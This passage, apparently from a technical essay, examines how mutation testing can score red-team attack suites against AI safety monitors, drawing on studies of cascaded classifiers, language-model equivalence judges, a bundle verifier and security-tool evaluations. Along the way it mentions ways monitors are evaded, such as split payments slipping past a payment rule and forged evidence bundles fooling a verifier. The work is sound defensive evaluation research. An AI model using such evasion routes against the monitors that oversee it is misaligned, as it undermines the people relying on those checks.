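Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş treat a stage with altered verdicts as a mutant and the collection of prompts as its test suite. Their mutants use the two fixed verdicts, random verdicts with the same share of "attack" answers as the real stage, or the stage's own verdicts in shuffled order. They count a mutant as killed only if, on the inputs where it and the original disagree, one of the two is right significantly more often. This is stricter than requiring a single changed verdict.

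They give three possible explanations when a mutant survives:

- The mutant may be nearly equivalent, because the stage can affect few inputs or hardly any harmless ones.
- The stage may be no better than chance on the inputs it receives, so random answers do just as well.
- The benchmark may be too weak to reveal a difference that exists.

More attacks are worth writing only if the benchmark is weak. The team should look at the routing and release rules if the mutant is nearly equivalent, and at the classifier if the stage is no better than chance.

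Under this criterion, a kill can also mean that the mutant is better than the original. The collection of 25,000 prompts killed the version of BARBICAN that always answered "attack", because all 12 changed decisions were improvements. That kill is a reason to repair or remove the arbitrator, but it is weak evidence that the test suite is thorough.

The researchers simulated a second cascade from public classifiers, in which one model routes uncertain inputs to another. Random mutants gave opposite results on two sets of prompts. The researchers did not run random or shuffled verdicts on BARBICAN itself. The number of harmless inputs in the independent set, and the number of correct decisions for both that set and the main corpus, can be calculated from the published counts of changed decisions.

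| | Main corpus | Independent set |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 25,000 | 2,003 |
| Inputs that the arbitrator can affect | 2,009 | 174 |
| Harmless inputs among them | 1,231 | 109 |
| Correct decisions on those it can affect | 1,750 (87%) | 98 (56%) |
| Random mutants killed | 200 of 200 | 9 of 200 |

The independent set's result in the bottom row is better explained by the arbitrator's poor performance than by a poor test suite. On that set, the arbitrator was right on 98 of the 174 inputs it could affect, while always answering "harmless" would have been right on 109. The nine kills are about as many as a 5 percent significance level would produce by chance, so they may all be false kills.

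The independent set is also large enough to have detected a good arbitrator. If the arbitrator had been right 87 percent of the time there, it would have disagreed with a coin flip on about 87 of the 174 inputs and been right on about 76 of those, far more than chance would explain. The set is too small to show whether an arbitrator that is right 56 percent of the time is slightly better than chance.

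The researchers also varied which 3,000 prompts reached the arbitrator, how freely the cascade released them and which classifier judged them. In every setting where most random mutants survived, either the stage could affect fewer than 100 harmless inputs or its AUC was below 0.7. They conclude that near-equivalent mutants or a stage performing at chance can explain all of these cases without assuming a fault in the benchmark.

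This conclusion is convincing for BARBICAN-like systems with thousands of test prompts, but it probably doesn't apply to most attack suites. An AUC of 0.69 is well above chance, so a larger benchmark might have distinguished some of those classifiers from random answers. And with 3,000 prompts per setting, the benchmark was unlikely to be weak. If a red team has 200 attacks and only five reach the arbitrator, the p-value is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.06, even when a mutant gets all five wrong and the original gets all five right. The suite could not kill any mutant of that stage under this criterion, however good the stage was.

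A team can usually tell the explanations apart with two quick checks. The first is to fix the stage's verdict to "attack" and then to "harmless", which shows how many attacks and harmless inputs the stage can affect. The second is to measure the stage's accuracy on those inputs, which shows whether it does better than guessing. If the stage can affect many inputs of both kinds and judges them well, a surviving mutant points to a gap in the test suite.

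### Language models as equivalence judges

Meta's ACH system uses a language model to judge equivalence. An engineer describes a concern, such as a past privacy fault. In response to separate prompts, the model writes a similar fault into a piece of code, judges whether the faulty version always behaves the same as the original, and writes a test to catch the fault. Foster and colleagues applied ACH to 10,795 classes of code. It produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed all existing tests, and 571 new tests. Engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests they reviewed.

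Of the 381 mutants that the researchers checked by hand, 36 percent were equivalent. Of the mutants that the model classified as equivalent or "unsure", 79 percent were equivalent (precision 0.79), but the model found only 47 percent of all the equivalent mutants (recall 0.47). Simple pre-processing raised precision to 0.95 and recall to 0.96. Much of the gain came from removing mutants that can be identified without judgement. A text comparison removed those identical to the original, and deleting comments removed many others in which the model had only added a comment claiming to introduce a bug.

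To see the effect on a score, suppose a suite is run against 100 mutants, of which 36 are equivalent, and kills 48 of the other 64. Its true score is 48/64, or 0.75.

| How the team removes equivalent mutants | Mutants left in the denominator | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 | 0.48 |
| Language model alone | 82 | 0.59 |
| Language model with pre-processing | 65 | 0.74 |
| Perfectly | 64 | 0.75 |

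The figures of 0.95 and 0.96 are unlikely to hold for prompts. A compiler ignores comments, but a language model processes every word of its prompt, so a tester can't safely strip anything out. A text comparison would catch only identical prompts, like those of the two airline specialists. The figures of 0.79 and 0.47 are more relevant, but they also come from code, where equivalence has a definite answer.

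Shu and colleagues tested how well thirteen language models or model families could identify equivalent mutants of Java and C programs. They used F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over equivalent and non-equivalent mutants. On Java, GPT-4 scored 54 percent when they simply asked it, while UniXCoder, a much smaller model that they trained on labelled examples, scored 87 percent. GPT-4 did little better than always answering "not equivalent", which would have scored 46 percent because only 15 percent of the Java test mutants were equivalent.

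Neither number is conclusive for monitors. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, and current models would probably do much better. UniXCoder's training and test mutants came from the same 19 programs, so its result may overstate how well it would do on new code. It also needed 1,652 labelled examples, and a team would have to run many pairs of prompts on many transcripts to build a similar collection for a monitor. Some of those labels would change whenever the company replaced the model.

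### Trying to kill the mutant first

It is often more informative to ask a model for a test that kills the mutant than for an opinion about equivalence. Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, had GPT-4o mini write tests for 7,380 mutants of Python programs and let it declare a mutant equivalent. At least one version of their method did so for 2,427 mutants. They then narrowed the list:

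- Tests that the model wrote for these same mutants killed 1,086 of them.
- Tests that it had written for other mutants killed another 599.
- Of the remaining 742, the researchers examined 122 by hand. They could kill 98 with simple tests, and the other 24 were equivalent.

If the 122 are a random sample, about 24/122 × 742, or 146, of the 2,427 mutants were really equivalent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 100 to 205. The model's verdict was therefore right only about 6 percent of the time. If the team had excluded everything the model flagged, it would have discarded more than 2,000 useful mutants.

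The same order of work suits an attack suite. A team would first run all its existing transcripts on every mutant, including transcripts written to test other rules, and then ask a model to write a transcript to kill each survivor. People would review only a random sample of the mutants that still survive. A transcript that kills a mutant shows that the mutant behaves differently from the original, unless the result is due to random variation. A failed attempt doesn't show that the two behave the same.

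ACH avoids most of the problem because engineers review the tests it generates and never have to look at surviving mutants. An equivalent mutant wastes some computing time but produces no test. A red team can work the same way if it uses mutants only to find missing attacks. It needs to know how many mutants are equivalent only if it also wants to publish a score.

### A range instead of a single score

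When nobody knows how many surviving mutants are equivalent, a team can report the lowest and highest scores that fit the evidence. Foster and colleagues do this for the tests that ACH generated, which killed 12 percent of the mutants that ACH's detector classified as non-equivalent, or 15 percent of the number of non-equivalent mutants estimated from the hand check.

Suppose a suite kills 120 of 200 prompt mutants. Of the 80 survivors, the team finds a killing attack for 20, confirms that 10 are nearly equivalent and leaves 50 undecided. The team has not yet added the 20 new attacks to the suite.

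- If none of the 50 is equivalent, the score is 120/190, or 0.63.
- If all 50 are equivalent, it is 120/140, or 0.86.

Reviewing a sample narrows this range quickly. If the team examines 25 of the 50 mutants at random and finds 10 equivalent ones, the best estimate for the whole group is 20, and the score is 120/170, or 0.71. The 95 percent confidence interval for the number of equivalent mutants among the 50 runs from about 13 to 27, so the score lies between 0.68 and 0.74, a range of six points instead of 23.

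The range covers only uncertainty about which mutants are equivalent. It doesn't account for false kills, for which the team needs a separate control, or for whether the mutants resemble real faults. If reviewers disagree about a mutant, it should stay in the undecided group.

The team also has to use the same tolerance for kills and for near-equivalence. If it excludes mutants that change flag rates by less than five points, it should not count a statistically significant two-point change as a kill. It should publish the tolerance and the set of transcripts with the score, because a larger tolerance can reclassify survivors as near-equivalent and raise the score without adding any attacks.

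## Whether scores predict the detection of new attacks

A team can correct its score for false kills and equivalent mutants and still not know what it implies about novel attacks, which nobody had thought of when the team wrote the suite. The claim that a score predicts the detection of such attacks can mean two things:

- A suite with a high score already exposes many of the weaknesses that attackers will find later.
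- A monitor that passes such a suite will stop novel attacks.

A test suite can be good at exposing a monitor's weaknesses while the monitor is still easy to get past. Suppose a monitor has ten weaknesses that attackers would eventually find, and the suite has a 60 percent chance of exposing each one. If the company repairs everything the suite exposes, the monitor passes the suite, but on average four weaknesses remain. The chance that none remains is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent, if the ten are independent. If the company repairs only 70 percent of what the suite exposes and accepts the rest as known problems, nearly six weaknesses remain on average.

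Most of the evidence concerns the first claim and comes from ordinary software security.

### A suite that reached 1.000

Hill's verifier recomputes the headline numbers in a bundle from the evidence inside it and rejects the bundle if they disagree. An outside auditor found that it accepted some bundles with false numbers, in one case because the evidence was empty, leaving nothing to compare. Hill merged the auditor's repair and then found four more kinds of forgery by hand. The deletion experiment came only after that. The whole suite killed 37 of 112 mutants in that experiment. The unit tests alone killed all 37, including the 10 that the tampered bundles could kill, so the bundles added nothing to the suite's score.

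The table sets the four forgeries against the mutants that survived.

| Class of forgery | Surviving mutants in the matching class |
|---|---|
| A false summary value that the verifier does not compare | 6 |
| An unrecognised severity label | 26 |
| A missing identification stamp | 4 |
| Evidence that no check reads | No refusal existed |

The match in three of the four cases, which Hill calls the method's strongest validation, is weaker evidence than it looks. The forgeries came before the measurement, so the match was not a prediction. Survivors were also so common that three of the 112 refusals picked at random would all be survivors about 30 percent of the time.

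Hill then repaired all four weaknesses and added a tampered bundle for each. Hill later wrote 75 tests, one for each refusal whose deletion had gone unnoticed in the first measurement, and kept adding tests as the verifier grew.

| Stage | Refusals scored | Killed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measurement | 112 | 37 | 0.330 |
| After the four repairs | 119 | 39 | 0.328 |
| After the 75 tests | 119 | 112 | 0.941 |
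| After tests for some newer refusals | 133 | 126 | 0.947 |
| After tests for the rest | 143 | 143 | 1.000 |

The repairs stopped the four forgeries, but the suite still killed 37 of the original 112 mutants. The repairs also added seven new refusals, and the suite tested only two of them. A red team could get the same result by adding one regression test after each incident. The suite would then catch a repeat of those incidents, but it would be no better at detecting faults elsewhere in the monitor.

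The rise to 0.941 is weak evidence that the tests improved in general, because a test written to fail when a particular refusal disappears will kill that mutant. Hill acknowledges that most of the gain comes from writing the tests this way. Showing a general improvement would require scoring the tests on mutants that nobody had in mind when writing them. Hill proposes choosing a second family of mutation operators in advance, including reversed comparisons and shifted limits, but has not yet run that experiment.

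The score gave a useful warning about code that Hill wrote later. An automated check rejected any version that scored below 0.940, and one version scored 0.925 (123/133), partly because Hill had added a comparison without testing it. The score fell four times during the project. Each time, the verifier had gained untested refusals, while the number of kills stayed the same or rose. A mutation score can thus show that a suite is falling behind the system it tests, although it predicts missing tests rather than attacks.

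Hill's first perfect score was wrong because two tests failed on the unmutated verifier after the four repairs, which led the experiment program to record all 119 mutants as killed. The program now stops if the unmutated verifier fails any test.

The later score of 1.000 was genuine, but the same auditor soon reported two more weaknesses in that version, and Hill reproduced both. In one, the verifier accepted a bundle and reported it as complete, even though it relied on evidence stored outside it. In the other, the verifier did not check most declared accuracy figures against the recorded failures. Even the project's own example of a valid bundle contained figures that didn't match. The verifier had no refusal for either situation, so mutation analysis had nothing to delete, and the suite exposed neither weakness.

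These two cases show that a suite with a perfect score on deletion mutants can still miss new weaknesses, but not how often high-scoring suites do so or whether a suite with a lower score would have missed more. Hill took all the measurements, and the published bundles come from Hill's own projects, so the audit is the only outside evidence.

### Mutants that reopen known vulnerabilities

In *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants*, Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023) used 45 vulnerabilities from Java programs, each with a repair and tests that reveal it. They made 16,409 mutants of the repaired programs by hiding one piece of code at a time and having a language model, CodeBERT, fill the gap. A mutant counted as mimicking a vulnerability if it failed exactly the same tests as the vulnerable program.

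Only 646 mutants, or 3.9 percent, met this standard, but together they mimicked 25 of the 45 vulnerabilities. One mutation restored the original denial-of-service weakness by disabling a check that keeps the program from looping forever on a malformed file. For 40 of the 45 vulnerabilities, at least one mutant failed a test that reveals the vulnerability.

Any suite drawn from the existing tests that scores 1.00 would expose the 25 vulnerabilities that have mimicking mutants, because only a test that reveals the vulnerability can kill such a mutant. A perfect score doesn't guarantee that a suite exposes the other 20. Most of them have only one revealing test, and every mutant it kills can also be killed by another test, so a suite could leave out the revealing test and still score 1.00.

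A partial score is harder to interpret because three vulnerabilities account for 471 of the 646 mimicking mutants. A suite that exposed only those three would kill nearly three-quarters of the mimicking mutants but might miss the other 22 vulnerabilities that have mimicking mutants. For an attack suite, it would make sense to count the distinct weaknesses that the killed mutants represent as well as the mutants themselves.

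Garg and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick out mimicking mutants before anyone runs the tests. On programs it had not seen in training, 80 percent of its picks were correct, and it found 51 percent of all mimicking mutants. A similar tool might help a red team concentrate on security faults, but it would need to be trained on past monitor failures.

Garg and Degiovanni studied the same collection again in *On the Coupling between Vulnerabilities and LLM-generated Mutants*. They report that 1.17 percent of the mutants that tests could kill were strongly coupled to vulnerabilities, and that 64.9 percent were not coupled at all. The coupled mutants still represented 14 of the 15 types of weakness in the collection. Mutants can therefore cover a wide range of vulnerabilities even though most of the total score reflects something other than vulnerabilities.

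Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, used a looser definition of coupling and found a higher rate. They examined 100 recent security fixes to C and C++ programs and judged that, in 71 cases, at least one of their mutation operators could reintroduce the vulnerability.

That number includes mutants that also break ordinary functions. Many repairs add a check that rejects dangerous inputs. Reversing the check lets those inputs through again, but it also makes the program reject valid ones, so almost any ordinary test kills the mutant. Suppose a company repairs the four-rule monitor by adding a rule that flags any change to an agent's permissions. A mutant that reverses this rule flags every transcript without such a change, so a harmless transcript of an agent buying printer paper is enough to kill it. The kill doesn't show that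 the suite contains a permission attack. Deleting the new rule gives a better mutant, because only a transcript that the new rule flags and the other rules miss can kill it.

Both studies mutated the repaired programs, so some of these mutants could not have existed before the repair.

### What planted faults reveal about security tools

In their main experiment, Görz and colleagues graded four fuzzers. They applied 31 mutation operators to seven programs, producing 141,278 mutants. Each fuzzer spent 48 hours generating inputs for the unmutated program, then an hour on each group of mutants that those inputs had not killed. Evaluating one fuzzer took about four years of processor time.

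The best fuzzer killed 8.8 percent of the mutants and the worst 7.5 percent. These scores are low partly because a mutant counted as killed only if it ended with a different exit code from the original, typically because it crashed. The researchers examined 100 surviving mutants by hand. Eleven were equivalent and five might have caused a crash, but the other 84 changed the program's behaviour in ways that a crash detector would probably miss. Comparing a monitor's verdicts avoids this problem, but it can still miss changes in which rules fired.

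The ranking of the fuzzers broadly agreed with earlier comparisons, which is some evidence that the scores are meaningful. But the study did not check whether the fuzzers with higher scores later found more new vulnerabilities.

An earlier experiment gives a reason for caution. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many of the planted bugs, including all 137 in one version of a data-processing tool, but none of the 50 known real vulnerabilities in the targets.

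Bundt and colleagues suggest that the difference came mainly from the bugs' locations. The planted bugs tended to be close to the main path that the fuzzers' inputs followed through the program, while the real ones were further away. Most of the planted bugs also took effect only when the input contained particular values, unlike ordinary mutants, so the result doesn't mean that mutation scores are worthless. But location could easily affect those scores too. If testers mutate only the monitor rules their attacks already set off, the score won't reflect weaknesses in the parts the attacks never reach.

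Two other projects planted faults in apps to find weaknesses in app-analysis tools. The share of faults detected measures the tool, not a test suite, so the relevant result for the first claim is whether the missed faults revealed undocumented weaknesses.

Scores predicted the detection of new attacks in both projects. *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques* (Ami, Kafle and colleagues, 2021) presents muSE, a tool that plants leaks of private data in Android apps. FlowDroid, a widely used analysis tool, missed 987 of 2,026 planted leaks. The researchers traced these misses to 13 undocumented flaws, one involving a component found in more than 90 percent of popular apps, and found another 12 flaws in two other tools.

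Each of the 25 flaws also affected at least one tool besides the one where the researchers first found it, sometimes even when the tools shared no code. Monitors that use the same language model or have similar designs might also share weaknesses, so an attack that gets past one would be worth trying on the others. FlowDroid's 13 flaws accounted for an average of 76 missed leaks each, so the number of missed leaks is a poor estimate of the number of flaws.

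The muSE study also shows why passing a suite once offers little lasting protection. FlowDroid's developers accepted a patch for one of the flaws, but the flaw reappeared in later releases. Two other flaws appeared in a newer version, although earlier versions had handled the same cases correctly. A company would therefore have to rerun its attacks after every update, including those that target weaknesses it has already fixed.

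Ami, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Why Crypto-detectors Fail*, applied the same idea to nine tools that look for mistakes in the use of cryptography. They collected 105 kinds of mistake from 20 years of publications and wrote mutation operators that express a mistake in different ways. Their system, MASC, used these operators to plant 20,303 mistakes in real programs. They examined a random sample of 350 mistakes that the tools had missed and identified 19 undocumented flaws in the tools. Some flaws affected several tools, so there were 76 instances in total.

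For 31 of the 76 instances, a plain textbook version of the mistake would also have revealed the flaw. Only variations on that version revealed the other 45. If monitors behave similarly, a suite with one standard attack for each category could miss more than half of such flaws. Varying the attacks can therefore help, but a mutation score will reflect this only if some mutants of the monitor fail on the variations and not on the standard attacks.

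The MASC study provides some evidence that these weaknesses matter in practice. The researchers found similar mistakes in public software, including projects that one of the nine tools had already scanned. But every kind of mistake they planted was older than the tools that missed it, so the results concern new variations on known problems, not wholly new attacks. The researchers separately discovered that some tools were not reading all of an app's code, which the planted mistakes had not revealed.

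Attackers who can study a defence and adapt to it tend to succeed more often than a fixed set of attacks would suggest.

### Two studies from 2026 that come close

Hill describes two recent studies of AI systems that bear on the first claim. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* compares the automated mutation scores of six set-ups of a language-model judge with their results in a manual study of precision, the share of reported issues that were real. To get the mutation scores, the researchers ran each set-up on 547 design diagrams with planted defects, which gave 3,282 judgements in total. The judges detected 82.4 percent of the defects.

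The correlation was 0.62, and the two measures put 11 of the 15 pairs of set-ups in the same order. This evidence is encouraging but weak. With six set-ups, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and two unrelated rankings would agree on at least 11 pairs about 14 percent of the time. The scores also measure the quality of judges rather than test suites, and they were not compared with the detection of defects discovered later.

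The other study, by Bilal and Mughal, looks at real defects but has no mutation score. The test suite for an AI assistant that finds rental homes grew to 1,553 cases in six weeks, and the tests kept passing while users encountered defects. Bilal and Mughal classified all 252 bug fixes and found that 110 defects, or 44 percent, had escaped detection in places that no test of a single component could observe, such as a live browser or the process from start to finish. In one case, a defect returned after a repair because the new test ran in the same artificial environment that had not revealed it the first time.

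An attack suite that feeds transcripts directly to a monitor has a similar blind spot for actions that never reach the monitor.

### A direct test of prediction

To test the first claim directly, researchers would have to score attack suites before anyone knew which weaknesses would turn up. They could do this in four steps:

1. For each of several monitors, teams build about 20 attack suites by different methods but with the same budget for staff time and computing. The researchers freeze the suites and record their mutation scores, along with the number of tests, the attack categories covered and the diversity of the attacks.
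2. Independent red teams look for failures in the monitors over the following months. They don't see the suites or their scores. The researchers also collect failures from ordinary use and from updates to the monitors.
3. Reviewers who don't know the scores group together failures that have the same cause, so that 50 rewordings of one attack count as one weakness.
4. Engineers make a separate repair for each weakness. The researchers run every frozen suite on the monitor with and without that repair, and count the weakness as already exposed if at least one test gets the right verdict only with the repair.

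The last step makes the same comparison used to identify a kill, but treats the repaired monitor as the original and the unrepaired one as the mutant. For example, the four-rule monitor misses a split payment until engineers change it to add up each day's payments. If a frozen suite already contains a split payment, the monitor's verdict on that test changes after the repair, which shows that the suite had exposed the weakness. A suite whose only payment test is a single $8,000 transfer had not exposed it, because the monitor flags that transfer both before and after the repair. If the monitor's verdicts vary between runs, the researchers need repeated runs and a control here too.

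Researchers testing whether scores predict detection should count weaknesses that were present when the suites were frozen separately from those that later updates introduced. A suite's score on weakened mutants should better predict whether it will detect damage from an update. Its score on strengthened mutants should better predict whether it will detect weaknesses that were there from the start, like the two that the auditor found after Hill's suite reached 1.000. If the two scores were combined, a poor forecast for one kind of weakness could hide a good forecast for the other.

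The mutation score also needs to be compared with measures that take less work. The table gives invented results for four suites that cost the same to build and run. Diversity is the average difference between a suite's attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Suite | Mutation score | Tests | Categories covered, of 8 | Diversity | Later weaknesses exposed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 120 | 6 | 0.55 | 18 |
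| B | 0.75 | 200 | 8 | 0.60 | 16 |
| C | 0.60 | 150 | 5 | 0.50 | 9 |
| D | 0.45 | 240 | 7 | 0.40 | 11 |

These suites form six pairs. Ranking by mutation score correctly identifies the better suite in five pairs, ranking by category coverage or by diversity does so in four, and ranking by number of tests does so in two. The mutation score's lead could be due to chance, since a random ranking would get at least five pairs right one time in six. Even with 20 suites, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

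If a suite exposes 20 of 40 weaknesses, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 35 to 65 percent. All the suites for one monitor are also tested on the same weaknesses, so a few unusual ones could change the whole ranking. The researchers would therefore need several monitors and dozens of distinct weaknesses for each.

The measures will probably overlap, because a suite that covers more categories should also kill more mutants. To test whether the mutation score improves prediction, the researchers could fit two forecasts on some of the monitors, one based on tests, categories and diversity and another that adds the score, and compare their errors on the rest. If adding the score doesn't reduce the errors, a company could use the simpler measures for prediction and still use surviving mutants to find missing tests.

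The choice of red teams could distort the results. If the red teams and the suite builders use the same language model to invent attacks, the suites will seem to cover the new weaknesses unusually well. Human experts might find different ones, so the researchers should include teams with different methods and report the results for each separately. Even then, they can count only the weaknesses that somebody finds.

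Testing the second claim would require another stage. The researchers could make several copies of each monitor and repair each copy using only the failures that one suite had exposed. New red teams would then attack the copies with equal budgets, without knowing which suite had guided the repairs. The researchers could compare how many kinds of attack succeeded and how much effort the first success took. If copies repaired using high-scoring suites resisted attacks no better than the other copies, a high score would be a poor reason to expect protection, even if those suites had exposed more weaknesses.

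A company can run a smaller version of the first test with its own records. It would score an archived attack suite from a year ago on the monitor used at that time, choosing the mutation operators without looking at the past year's failures. It would then count how many of those failures the suite had already exposed, using the same comparison with and without each repair. One company would have too few suites to measure a correlation, but it would learn which failures its old suite missed and whether any surviving mutant had indicated them.
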